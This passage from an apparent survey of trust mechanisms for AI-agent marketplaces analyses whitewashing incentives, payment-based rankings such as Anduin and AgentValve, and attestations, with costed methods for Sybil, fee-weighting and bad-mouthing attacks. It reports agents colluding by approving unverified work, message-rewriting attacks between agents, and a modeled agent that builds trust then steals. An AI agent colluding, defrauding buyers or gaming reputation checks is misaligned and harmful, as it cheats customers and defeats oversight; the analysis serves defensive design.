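A reputation penalty hurts only a seller that keeps its identity, and the merchants in Yang and colleagues' study had no way to abandon theirs. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses what happens when sellers can abandon their identities. Its model is purely theoretical and assumes an agent that calculates its long-run profit correctly.

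In each round, customers entrust the agent with a volume of business v, which grows with the agent's rating and the length of its record. An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of volume. A dishonest one can instead take a share θ of the volume once, pay κ to return, and start again with a newcomer's small volume v₀. A payoff in the next round is worth β times the same payoff now.

The algebra is simplest when reputations change so slowly that volume stays practically constant. Honest work is then worth fv/(1 − β) in total. If the agent would work honestly after its return, it does better to stay honest now when

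fv/(1 − β) ≥ θv − κ + βfv₀/(1 − β).

In one of Gatta and colleagues' examples, f is 0.06, θ is 0.7, κ is 0.05, v₀ is 0.01 and the largest possible volume is 1. With β at 0.9, the left side is 0.6v and the right side is 0.7v − 0.0446, so honesty is more profitable when v is below 0.446. The agent gets 0.180 from staying honest and 0.165 from stealing at a volume of 0.3, compared with 0.480 and 0.515 at a volume of 0.8. This agent would serve customers well while it built up a record, then steal from them once its reputation had brought in enough business.

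If returning is free, the agent gains even more by stealing again under each new name, which changes the comparison. The table shows the result for two values of β.

| Weight on the next round, β | Returning costs 0.05 | Returning is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Honest up to a volume of 0.446 | Never honest |
| 0.95 | Always honest | Honest only above a volume of 0.266 |

When the discount factor β is 0.95, the agents that cheat are those with little business, because they have little to lose. This depends on whether a lifetime of fees on one unit of volume, f/(1 − β), is worth more than the share θ that the agent can steal. Here the fees are worth more when β is above about 0.914. β is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, so reputation should restrain a busy agent better than one that gets an occasional large job.

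A market can restore honesty by making it more expensive to return. With β at 0.9, raising κ from 0.05 to 0.106 would be enough at every volume. The market can also require the agent to deposit a share of the volume it handles and forfeit the deposit if it steals. If tying up money costs the agent 3% of the deposit per round, a deposit of about 8% of volume would be enough. But deposits reduce what honest agents earn from extra business, and Gatta and colleagues prove that this gives them less reason to invest in quality.

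The simple formula may understate the appeal of cheating because it assumes that a new identity never grows beyond v₀. A thief that could quickly rebuild its reputation would lose less by abandoning the old one. On the other hand, the formula ignores the cost of doing good work. Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer and found that the threshold becomes less accurate as reputations change faster.

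They also found that making a cheat start again under a new name generally leads to less cheating than letting it keep the old one. An agent that changes its name loses its record, even though this tactic, called whitewashing, is usually considered an escape. If ratings react slowly, an agent that steals once without changing its name may keep most of its reputation and customers.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, examined an older way to discourage traders from switching identities. Established traders treat every newcomer badly for a while, so anyone who takes a new name has to go through that treatment again. This is unfair to honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable pattern of behaviour in their model supports much more cooperation.

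### Keeping the name and changing the model

An owner can do the reverse of whitewashing by keeping an agent's good name while switching to a cheaper language model. The more slowly the ratings update, the longer the owner profits from the switch. Gatta and colleagues don't model this, but the incentive is similar to that of a thief that keeps its name. A penalty may also come too late to influence the model that earned the good record, since the owner has already replaced it.

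*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a test for whether switching an agent's underlying model matters. The test compares the agent's behaviour before and after the switch, with its instructions and memory unchanged, and counts a difference only if it is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same model. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) hypothesises that a model that inherits its predecessor's history may also pick up its habits. If so, the agent's ratings from before the switch would still be somewhat informative.

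Telling an agent that its trading partner has been replaced may not make it more careful. In an experiment in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), an agent learned to approve its partner's work without verification, and the researchers then replaced the partner with a new agent under the same name. The first agent accepted unverified work in 73% of its decisions, whether or not it was notified of the change. None of the reasons it gave for its 146 decisions after the notice mentioned the replacement. The new agent never accepted unverified work. The experiment tested collusion rather than buying, but a buyer that relies on a familiar name could make the same mistake.

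### Message, payoff and identity

Remedies can limit which claims agents believe, make cheating less profitable, or make identities harder to discard or reuse.

| Remedy | Acts on | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against a ledger | Message | The claim concerns something the ledger records. |
| Mediation | Payoff | The mediator can tell whether both sides delivered. |
| Warranty or deposit | Payoff | Someone can establish the breach, and victims report it. |
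| Penalty based on complaints | Payoff | Most complaints are honest, and the seller keeps its identity. |
| Entry fees or dues for newcomers | Identity | Honest newcomers can afford them. |
| Fresh tests after a change of model | Identity | The buyer learns of the change and acts on it. |

Checking messages against the ledger does not catch insinuations about motive, so a market where they are likely needs a remedy that works even when agents hold false beliefs. Mediation is such a remedy for goods that a program can count. For goods of hidden quality, the choice is mostly between deposits and reputation penalties, and deposits are better when sellers can easily create new identities. A seller can escape a reputation penalty by registering again, because the penalty only reduces future sales under the old identity, but it cannot escape losing a deposit it handed over before cheating.

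Deposits also give attackers a new kind of false message to send, the false challenge. In TruthMarketTwin, the platform knew the true quality of every product, so a false challenge always failed and cost the buyer $1. A real platform would have to decide whom to believe, and a dishonest buyer could win $7 by persuading it that a good product was bad. To make false challenges unprofitable, the platform would have to reject at least seven in eight of them, or charge more than $1 to file a challenge, which would also discourage buyers with real grievances.

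## Ratings built from payments: Anduin and AgentValve

A platform that can't tell which agents to believe can judge providers by what agents have paid them instead of by reviews. A false rating on the ERC-8004 registry costs a fraction of a cent, whereas an agent that pays a provider $8 gives up the full $8. Payments through x402, the protocol many agents use to pay for services, also appear on a public blockchain, so the platform doesn't have to ask buyers for reviews.

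Rating providers by total sales doesn't work, because an attacker can pay itself and lose only the fees, much as the rings in Kolonin and colleagues' market bought from their own members. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, proposed weighting each payment by the payer's reputation. In their example, 10,000 new wallets pay a spam service $1 each, and 50 established traders pay a legitimate service $5,000 in total. The new wallets have no reputation, so their payments don't raise the spam service's rating.

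As a side effect, their formula lets an attacker bad-mouth a competitor by paying it from new wallets. The formula averages the reputations of a service's payers, with weights that grow with the logarithm of each payment, so every payment from a new wallet pulls the average down. If the 50 traders paid $100 each, 333 payments of $1 from new wallets would halve the score that the legitimate service gets from its customers.

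Anduin and AgentValve avoid both problems by calculating how much trust can reach a stranger from one buyer's position in the network.

### Flow and cuts

Anduin and AgentValve both build on maximum flow, which treats trust relationships as pipes of limited capacity. Their protection comes from cuts, which are sets of pipes whose removal would separate the buyer from the provider. A cut's capacity is the sum of its pipes' capacities.

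Zhang and colleagues, who designed AgentValve, give an example in which only two links lead from honest agents to an attacker, each with a capacity of 10. The attacker opens four extra accounts and gives the links among its own accounts a capacity of 1,000. Any flow from the honest agents to the attacker has to cross the first two links, which form a cut with a capacity of 20, so the flow couldn't exceed 20 even if the attacker had 10,000 accounts.

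By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. If no cut between the buyer and the attacker has a capacity below 20, the flow can reach the full 20.

### Bazaar puts credit on hold

*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) applies this idea to marketplaces such as eBay. A sale that satisfies the buyer creates a link between buyer and seller with a weight equal to the price. Before a new sale, the marketplace calculates the maximum flow between the two parties and flags the sale if the flow is less than the price.

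In their example, A wants to buy something for $10 from D. They have never dealt with each other, but both have traded with B and C. The marketplace finds $2 of flow through B and $8 through C, and puts that much credit on hold. If A is satisfied, the marketplace restores the credit and creates a direct $10 link between A and D. If A complains, the credit is permanently lost. If A gives neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, the marketplace restores the credit but creates no new link.

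The hold prevents Kerr and Cohen's reputation-lag attack, in which a seller uses the same credit for hundreds of sales before the first complaint arrives. It also limits a seller's total theft to the value of its honest sales, because each theft that a buyer reports uses up links the seller earned through those sales. Invented sales among the seller's own accounts don't raise this limit. But a seller that has delivered $1,000 of goods can still take another $1,000 and send nothing.

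Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of feedback from eBay's British site, covering 8.9 million purchases in five categories. Among users with at least five transactions, Bazaar wrongly flagged between 1% and 5% of good sales, depending on the category. They also estimate that it would have flagged £164,792 of sales that ended in negative feedback, or 36% of the total. They calculated this from Bazaar's limit by adding up the amount by which the value of each seller's bad sales exceeded that of its good ones, so checking each sale in turn could give a different number.

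### Anduin's three scores

Bazaar gives a yes or no for one seller, but an agent choosing among hundreds of sellers needs a ranking. *Anduin*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, builds a ranking from x402 payments. The data cover 157 days from March to August 2026 and contain 66.1 million payments on 16 blockchains, worth $6.1 million in total. In these payments, 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers, and the median payment was one cent.

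Anduin scores a provider the buyer doesn't know (the candidate) only if a route of three payments connects them. The buyer and another customer (a co-user) must both have paid a provider the buyer knows, and the co-user must also have paid the candidate.

In the paper's example, the buyer has paid a known provider $4. One co-user has paid the known provider and the candidate $8 each, and a second has paid them $1 each. Anduin offers three ways to score the candidate.

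| Score | How it treats the buyer's $4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | Both co-users share it, as in an ordinary maximum flow. | 4 |
| Sum | Each co-user gets its own copy. The first can pass on $4 and the second $1. | 5 |
| Amplified | The system multiplies it by the number of co-users on these routes, here two, and lets them share the $8. | 8 |

The flow score is capped at the buyer's total spending, which leaves many candidates tied at the maximum. This happened for 78% of the buyers in the evaluation. The sum and amplified scores separate the candidates better because they increase with each additional co-user.

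In all three, an attacker's score can't exceed the money it has paid to honest providers. The proof assumes that the buyer's known providers are honest and that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's provider. Let m be the total that the attacker's accounts have paid to the buyer's known providers.

1. Every route to the attacker's provider ends with a payment from one of the attacker's own accounts, since nobody else has paid it.
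2. To be on a route, that account must have paid one of the known providers. These payments form a cut between the buyer and the attacker's provider, with capacity m, so the flow score is at most m.
3. The amplified score enlarges only the buyer's own links, which come before this cut. The cut still has capacity m, so the amplified score is at most m too.
4. For the sum score, no account can contribute more than it has paid to the known providers. Together the accounts contribute at most m.

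The attacker can pay its own provider any amount and lose only the fees, but those payments raise the provider's score only to the extent that the attacker's accounts have also paid honest providers.

To outrank the candidate in the example, the attacker would have to pay the known provider a little over $5 under the sum score and a little over $8 under the amplified score. Under the flow score, it could tie with the candidate by paying $4 but couldn't outrank it by paying more. If the buyer only counted co-users, three accounts making tiny payments would be enough. Their six payments would cost about ten cents in fees, at the average fee of 1.7 cents that *Anduin* assumes.

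### Accuracy and the cost of an attack

The researchers calculated the scores from 90 days of payments and tested whether the scores could predict which new provider each buyer would pay next. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days, and 813 of those chose an established provider they had never paid before. These buyers had an average of 381 candidates.

The researchers then calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put its own provider first, or among the top 25, on the lists of all 813 buyers.

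| Ranking method | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers counted | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Co-users counted | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Co-users' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Anduin, flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified score predicted about as well as counting co-users (the two differed by roughly three buyers) and cost 23 times as much to defeat. The 23.6% accuracy in the paper's summary comes from a version that uses the logarithm of each payment, while the $8,259 comes from the version in the table. The advantage shrinks to a factor of 11 if the attacker only needs to reach the top 25. A buyer that compares the prices of its 25 best-ranked candidates would therefore be much easier for an attacker to reach than one that always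 takes the first.

The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days. But an attacker wouldn't have to target all of them. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and taking first place on its list cost $291, or 2.3% of that. An attacker who delivered nothing would recover the $291 by diverting slightly more than 2.3% of the buyer's next $12,612.

The cost estimates also count payments to honest providers as a loss, although the attacker gets a service in return. A company whose agents already buy a lot from popular providers has already made the co-user payments that the attack requires. If it then opens a dishonest service, it can get a high score among those providers' other customers for little more than the fees.

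Attackers can also exploit how the score counts fees. The version in the table adds 1.7 cents to the weight of every payment, assuming that the payer covers the transaction fee. Usually, though, a facilitator (a service that submits x402 payments to the blockchain) pays it, as Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* An attacker could make 1,000 payments of a tenth of a cent to a known provider and get $18 of weight for $1. Counting only the amount paid would prevent this and reduce the amplified score's accuracy only from 22.8% to 22.5%.

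### If a known provider is hostile

The proof assumes that all the buyer's known providers are honest, but an attacker can become a known provider by doing one honest job. The attacker's other accounts can then all become co-users by paying that provider, at no real cost because the money stays with the attacker.

How much this helps depends on the score. Suppose the buyer has paid the hostile provider $4. Under the flow score, no more than $4 can pass through that provider, however many accounts are behind it. Under the sum and amplified scores, each additional account can add another $4 of reputation for two fees, so a hundred accounts would add $400 for about $3.40. The two scores that predict well, sum and amplified, therefore lose their protection when a single known provider is hostile.

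Limiting how many times the system may count the buyer's $4 would restore some of it, but would also make good candidates harder to tell apart. *Anduin* does not test such a limit.

### If honest buyers have paid the attacker

The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's provider, because any such payment "would reflect genuine service, not manipulation". But an honest buyer might pay for a translation and receive nonsense. Without this assumption, the limit on the attacker's score becomes m plus the amount honest buyers have paid the provider, so each successful swindle can make the next one easier.

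Anduin has no way to register a complaint. This protects its ratings from false complaints like those in the example of agents A and B, but it also means that even a hundred cheated buyers couldn't change a seller's rating by complaining.

An x402 payment is weak evidence of a good deal, because the blockchain records it the same way whether or not the buyer was satisfied. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) points out that a standard x402 payment is final, with no hold that returns the money to the buyer if the seller fails to deliver. *SoK* (2026) reports tests in which a buyer could pay in advance and receive no service, and trying again did not restore it.

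Repeat business would be better evidence, since a cheated buyer is unlikely to return, but 51% of the buyer-provider pairs in Anduin's data had only one payment between them. The researchers also tried weighting each relationship by the number of days on which the buyer had paid. This gave their best accuracy, 25.5%, and would force an attacker to spread its payments over weeks. They left it out of the cost comparison because they could not put a price on waiting. It may still be the most useful version, because it rewards providers that buyers return to.

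### How many of the payments are genuine

The accuracy test also depends on the payments being real purchases. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base from September 2025 to June 2026. They traced which wallets had funded which others and where the money went afterwards, then sorted the payments into three classes.

| Class | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
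| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the payment leaves the payer's group, or the payer has no known group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In one internal group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which returned 98% of the money to the account that had funded the wallets. Public rankings of x402 services count completed payments, so operators have a reason to produce them in bulk.

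As with the registry's reviewers, a shared funder doesn't prove that the internal payments are fake, and the ledger can't show whether a service was delivered. The unattributed payments haven't all been shown to be purchases either. Of the $44.1 million in total payments, Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 of unattributed money to services listed in the main x402 catalogue. They estimate that genuine purchases total between $187,861 and $20.3 million.

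Closed loops of this kind don't directly raise anyone's Anduin score. If no wallet in the group has paid an honest buyer's known providers, no route leads from that buyer into the group. This is an improvement on rankings that count payments or customers.

The loops could still have distorted the accuracy test. *Anduin* removed payments from a wallet to itself but not payments within linked groups, and its 90-day sample falls inside the period that Ling and colleagues studied. When an operator moves a fleet of wallets to a new recipient, the first wallets to move make the others' choices predictable. Some of the 813 buyers may be such wallets, which would make every method based on co-users look more accurate than it is. Repeating the test without linked wallets would show how much of the 22.8% remains.

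Anduin's routes also require providers to share customers. Ling and colleagues compared the 40 largest recipients and found that the typical pair shared no payers. Many of these recipients belong to the closed groups, so smaller, genuine services may share more customers.

Even the number of sellers is uncertain. Jin and colleagues counted 84,314 on Base alone in the 30 days up to early August 2026, while *Anduin* found 50,390 providers on 16 blockchains over five months. The two studies use different rules to decide which transfers are x402 payments. TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics company, found that a single payment contract dominated the identifiable x402 trade on Base in the first half of 2026, which leaves little data for a method that relies on customers' independent choices.

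### AgentValve reserves trust for each payment

Anduin recommends a provider but doesn't restrict how much the buyer then pays it. AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, restricts that amount by turning Bazaar's check into a program on a blockchain that must approve each payment before the money moves.

Each link in its network has a direction and a capacity, which is how much one agent trusts another. To make a payment, the buyer's software finds one or more paths to the provider with enough capacity to carry the full amount. The program checks the paths, transfers the money and reserves that amount of capacity on every link in them, so the reserved capacity can't support another payment.

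Suppose agent E pays C $5 along a path through B. The program reserves 5 units on the link from E to B and 5 on the link from B to C. E's feedback determines what happens next.

| Feedback from the buyer | Reserved capacity | Direct link from E to C |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes available again | Grows by 5 |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | Becomes available again | No change |
| Negative | Disappears permanently | No change |

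Negative feedback reduces how much more C can take through the same links and lowers E's trust in B, but it doesn't return E's $5, which C already has.

The cut limits losses because any payment from an honest buyer to the attacker has to reserve at least its own value on the links between the honest agents and the attacker. If those links have a total capacity of $20, honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk at any one time, counting both payments that await feedback and new ones that the program would still approve. The attacker can't raise this limit by opening accounts or by having them praise one another.

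The limit applies only at any one moment, so total losses over time can be larger. If buyers fail to notice a bad result before the deadline, the system treats their silence as neutral and frees the capacity, so the attacker can take another $20. Buyers that mistake bad work for good do more damage, because their positive feedback increases the attacker's capacity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A longer deadline would help buyers notice failures but would also tie up honest agents' capacity for longer.

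To test the limit, Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 fake identities to several networks. The amount at risk stayed the same under AgentValve, but it grew in proportion to the number of identities under two policies based on total ratings or total sales. This confirms that the program does what the theorem requires, but the result was certain in advance because the researchers placed every fake identity behind a cut of fixed capacity. The test does not show how much capacity honest agents would give an attacker that tried to earn it.

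### Buyers that destroy trust

Because negative feedback permanently removes capacity, a malicious buyer can use it to damage honest agents. The buyer sends a payment along a path through them and reports a failure, and every link on the path loses capacity.

AgentValve makes the attacker pay for access first. It needs a link to an honest agent, and it gets one only by paying such an agent and giving positive feedback. The program also limits the number of links in a path to a maximum H. If P is the total that the attacker's accounts have paid honest agents, the capacity D that they can destroy among honest agents satisfies

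D ≤ (H − 1)P.

The 1 is subtracted because at least one link on the path is the attacker's own link into the honest network, and the negative feedback uses up that link too.

Suppose H is 4. The attacker pays an honest agent A $10, reports that it was satisfied, and gets a $10 link to A. It then sends $10 to agent D along a path through A, B and C, and complains. If D is honest, the complaint destroys $10 of capacity on each link from A to B, B to C and C to D, or $30 in all. The attacker has paid honest agents $20 by then, so the limit on the damage is $60, twice the damage it did.

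If D is another of the attacker's accounts, the second payment comes back to the attacker. The attacker has then destroyed $20 of trust between honest agents for the $10 it paid A, and has also received whatever service A provided. Zhang and colleagues say their formula can't give the true cost of an attack because it doesn't subtract the value of such services or refunds.

They also measured the damage on a network built from real Ethereum payments between owners of registered agents. The network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, and the researchers assumed that every payment had satisfied the payer. With paths of up to eight links, five simulated attackers destroyed an average of $3.60 of capacity for each dollar they paid honest agents, compared with a theoretical maximum of $7.

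The dollar amount destroyed can understate the harm, because some links matter far more than others. In a separate test where all links had equal capacity, removing the five most central links disconnected 30% of the pairs of owners that had a path between them, while removing five at random disconnected less than 1%. An attacker with a modest budget would presumably target the central links.

A malicious buyer can also do harm without complaining. It can reserve capacity, stay silent until the deadline, and then reserve the same capacity again. If the payments go to its own provider, it loses only the fees. Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting how many payments a little-trusted buyer can have open at once, but they leave this for later work.

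### What the check costs

A payment along a direct link costs $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees, depending on how busy the network is. This is about three times the fee for an ordinary transfer. Positive feedback adds another $0.01 to $0.07. A payment along a path of eight links costs $0.11 to $0.56.

Zhang and colleagues expect direct links to be common, because 87% of the transfers in their Ethereum data were repeat payments between the same two owners. But the median x402 payment is one cent, so at these prices the check would cost at least four times as much as the typical purchase. A cheaper blockchain would reduce the cost. The check is also easier to justify for larger payments, where choosing a bad provider also does more harm.

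AgentValve would also block many honest payments in a sparse market. In the Ethereum data, a path connected only 1.8% of possible pairs of buyer and provider. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 payments between connected pairs, and AgentValve could approve only half of them, even with generous limits on the paths. It approved nearly all payments on artificial networks with about six links per agent. The check could therefore work well in a busy market, but a young market might never become busy if half of its payments fail.

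### How a newcomer gets started

A buyer that has never paid anyone has no Anduin routes to follow, and a provider that no co-user has paid gets no score. *Anduin* suggests that new buyers begin with a curated list of providers. But if a provider on the list is hostile, the buyer's first purchase breaks the assumption that the sum and amplified scores depend on.

A suitable list may also be hard to find. *Anduin* gives the x402 Bazaar, a catalogue run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and unrelated to Post and colleagues' system, as an example of curation. A new buyer would need a much more selective list. Ling and colleagues found that two recipients accounted for 77% of the Bazaar's listings on Base and had earned about $2,234 between them. Only 52% of the listed hosts still answered with a request for payment.

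AgentValve relies on "TrustRoots", agents that its designers assume to be honest and give some initial capacity. A new buyer can make its first payment through one of them. A new provider can buy its first link from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, so an attacker that pays $5 can initially put only $5 of buyers' money at risk. An honest provider pays the same $5 but can reuse the capacity after each satisfied customer, and gains new links from positive feedback.

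Post and colleagues' system placed less of a burden on newcomers. A new user could borrow trust from friends, who would lose some of their own links if the user cheated, or leave a refundable deposit with the marketplace. Few software agents have friends to vouch for them, although their principals might. A deposit would suit honest providers better than a fee, but it would protect buyers less when they don't notice a fraud in time, because the cheat would recover the deposit and keep the stolen money.

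Like EigenTrust, both designs avoid the limit in Cheng and Friedman's theorem only by treating some accounts differently, and newcomers need someone else to choose those accounts for them. If an attacker gets onto the list or takes over a root, every new buyer that relies on that list or root will trust the attacker from the start.

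## Attestation: what signatures, receipts and hardware proofs can vouch for

Anduin and AgentValve treat payments as evidence of good service, although a payment record shows only that money moved. A buyer can look for other attestations, meaning checkable statements about an agent or a transaction. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) matches claims with evidence: a transaction number for a payment, a signed delivery receipt for a service, and a validator's identity and deposit for a claim that someone checked the work.

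Suppose agent X pays agent Y $5 to translate a one-page notice. Y does the job well, and X gives it a rating of 100. Agent Z, which needs a translator for a 40-page contract, later reads that rating. X and Y secretly have the same owner, so the owner still has the $5. Everything X says about the job is true, but Z also needs to know whether X was an independent customer and whether Y can translate contracts.

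### Signatures and altered messages

X signs its rating with a private key, a secret number that only X should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that X's private key signed that exact text. If someone changes the 100 to a 10 before the rating reaches Z, the check fails.

Z can't rely on noticing such a change by reading the message. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, 2026) tested an attacker that intercepted and rewrote messages between language-model agents working on a shared task. It spread its changes over several rounds and kept each altered message close in meaning to the original. The attack succeeded at high rates across tasks, models and team structures, and was harder to detect than earlier attacks.

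The attacker in that study controlled only the connections between agents, so signature checks would have exposed every rewritten message, however natural it looked. They would not have helped against the smear on Microsoft's network, because Bob wrote it himself and could have signed it.

The signature also has to cover the rating's context. If X signs only the words "excellent work, 100", Y can attach them to a different job or reuse them next year. An early version of ERC-8004, by De Rossi and colleagues, avoided this by requiring signed permissions, each of which named the agent, the reviewer's address and the blockchain, and set an expiry time and a limit on the number of ratings.

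X's signature passes all these checks. It tells Z that whoever holds X's key praised Y for this job.

### Receipts for payment and delivery

Almost no ratings on the ERC-8004 registry include proof of payment. Suppose agent X includes it when rating agent Y. Agent Z can then look up the transaction and see that X sent Y $5. This check excludes reviewers that never paid, but if X and Y are colluding, the $5 stays between them and they lose only the transaction fee.

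Z could also check who else has rated Y. If X is the only rater, the two may be colluding, or Y may be a new agent with one real customer. Having only one rater is also common. According to ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, a count from early December 2026, 92% of rated ERC-8004 agents had exactly one.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a signed receipt for completed work. The buyer's payment stays in escrow until the buyer has verified the result. The buyer then signs a statement that the provider completed a particular task on a given date and to a given specification. A buyer can truthfully sign that a provider translated a one-page notice without errors. Another agent that reads the specification will see that the job was easy, but if its software only counts receipts, a hundred such notices will make the provider look like an experienced translator.

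Receipts can also cover subcontractors. If Y passes part of Z's contract to agent W, Y checks W's work and gives Z a signed report on it with the finished translation. Z then checks Y's work and confirms that Y verified W's. Z has no agreement with W, so it holds Y responsible for W's mistakes. If Y and W are colluding, Z has to rely on that liability, because Y's signed report is not independent evidence about W's work.

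### Credentials for particular kinds of work

A credential is a statement about an agent, signed by a third party called the issuer. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* presents a draft system that links an agent to a web domain and shows that the agent has a current registration and holds the right key. Registering a domain costs much more than posting a rating on Base, but one owner could easily afford separate domains for X and Y. A credential that named the legal owner would reveal that X and Y share one, but it would not reveal that two separate companies had agreed to praise each other.

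Tomašev and colleagues propose replacing a single reputation score with a portfolio of credentials for particular kinds of work. Z could then search for agents that hold a legal translation credential from a reputable consortium. This would help against Y, whose short notices are poor evidence that it can translate a contract.

But in this proposal other agents can issue credentials too, so X could certify Y as a legal translator. Z still has to decide which issuers to believe. Even accurate credentials can mislead a buyer that treats success in one skill as evidence of another, as in Xia and Wang's attack.

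Credentials also go out of date. Hu and Rong (2025) warn in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* that a credential can outlast the good behaviour it describes if the issuer is slow to revoke it. Short lifetimes reduce this risk, as in Mittal's proposal that evidence should expire. But the issuer then has to test agents more often, and somebody has to pay for the tests.

### Proving which program ran

Two techniques can show Z which program produced a result. The first is a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor meant to keep out even the machine's owner. The processor signs a fingerprint (a short number computed from the code) of the program inside the enclave. Z compares this with the fingerprint of the program Y advertised. Tomašev and colleagues propose that Z do this before sending Y anything confidential. Z has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer, and Hu and Rong point out that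 attackers can target both the chip and its supply chain.

The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. Y proves that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. Z can check the proof without seeing the private data behind it, but Y needs a lot of computation to produce it.

Either technique could confirm that Y's model ran as advertised even if it mistranslated a clause. Hu and Rong write that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment". Recording the result on a blockchain doesn't help either. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that a blockchain can't determine whether a model's reasoning is correct or the information it retrieved is true.

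The proof may also cover less than a buyer assumes. Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a draft standard for verifying agents, includes a zero-knowledge proof that a verification took place. A buyer would still need to know what the verifier checked and how carefully.

A contributor to the public discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' standard similarly argues that publishing a program's fingerprint doesn't prove that the program did the work. The contributor wants evidence that links the principal, the agent, the program that ran and the action the principal authorised. Without such evidence for each job, Y could use a strong model for X's notice and a cheap one for Z's contract.

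### Validators that risk a deposit

Another way to check a computation is to have someone else repeat it. ERC-8004's validation registry records such checks. The provider's owner or operator posts a request that names a validator and links to the job's inputs and outputs. Only that validator can answer, with a number from 0 (failed) to 100 (passed), which it can update later by answering again. In their first draft, De Rossi and colleagues allowed for several kinds of validator, including a single trusted agent, a committee and a service backed by deposits. The registry itself does not hold deposits or impose penalties.

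Since the provider chooses the validator, Y could name a third account with the same owner and receive a perfect 100. The registry lets a reader count only answers from validators the reader selects, but Z would need a trustworthy list of validators, just as it would need one of reviewers.

AgentChain, a system on Base, shows how a deposit could discipline the worker. As its developers describe it in the discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' standard, a dispute works like this:

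1. The client puts its payment in escrow, and the worker locks up a deposit and submits a result.
2. During a challenge period, anyone who disagrees with the result can dispute it.
3. The two sides compare their records of the computation at intermediate points and find the first stretch on which they disagree. Each round narrows this stretch to an eighth of its length, so 11 rounds are enough to find a single disputed step among 4 billion.
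4. A proof of that one step settles the dispute. The loser's deposit goes to the winner.

This avoids repeating the whole computation on the blockchain, which would be far too expensive. But both sides must be able to reproduce the computation exactly. Language-model services usually choose words partly at random, so even an honest provider can produce a different translation on a second run. The parties could fix the random choices in advance, but small differences between processors can still change the output.

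Deposits would not deter X and Y. AgentChain lets any observer raise a dispute, but Y translated the notice correctly, so there is nothing to dispute. In the design by Tomašev and colleagues, the task counts as successful unless the buyer challenges it within a set period and posts a matching deposit. X would never challenge Y, so Y could safely put up a deposit of any size.

The main blockchains may still have no validation registry. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found none in service by mid-May 2026. In July, 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had deployed the standard's production contracts on its own blockchain, and that the deployment had been accepted into the standard's official repository on 11 June. That deployment included only the identity and reputation registries. Someone could have deployed a validation registry later or unofficially, and AgentChain's developers have written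 a contract to connect their system to one, but nobody appears to have confirmed one on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base.

### Recording how strong the evidence is

A rating can also state how someone checked the work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a system for software tasks in which every record includes the agent, the task, the outcome, the method of verification and the strength of that method. Running the code's tests counts as stronger evidence than an automated scan of the code, and a hostile review by experts counts as stronger still. Each agent has a separate record, or "card", for each kind of work.

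Chishti and colleagues give the example of a client who needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, plus 10 security tasks that only automated scanners checked. Another has completed only 50 debugging tasks but also 30 security audits, which experts reviewed and found successful 85% of the time. A single overall score would favour the first agent, but their system ignores the debugging records and favours the second. It could still consider the first agent if that agent put up a larger deposit.

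The design has three layers: one where agents do their work, one that calculates reputations, and one that stores the records. This separation lets developers change the scoring formula without rebuilding the storage. The full records stay off the blockchain, which holds only their hashes, so nobody can alter a record unnoticed.

Storing the fingerprints publicly also helps buyers detect withheld reports. In the example at the start, a relay could put agent B ahead of agent A by hiding 12 of A's 18 good reports. If the blockchain listed 20 fingerprints for A and the relay supplied only 8 reports, the buyer would know that 12 were missing. But it could not recover them from the fingerprints, so someone still has to keep the reports available.

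Chishti and colleagues haven't tested the system, and they acknowledge that an agent and a verifier could collude to produce false approvals. To counter this, they suggest assigning verifiers at random. If a fifth of the verifiers were dishonest, a randomly chosen one would approve bad work 20% of the time. That would fall to about 10% if two out of three had to approve, and 0.8% if all three did. These figures assume that attackers can't register large numbers of verifiers, and that an agent can't keep resubmitting its work until a panel approves it.

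Random assignment also does nothing about X and Y, because honest verifiers would approve the notice too. The cards separate debugging from security work, but not easy jobs from hard ones within the same field. A measure of difficulty would help, provided X doesn't set it.

### Which proofs the protocols use

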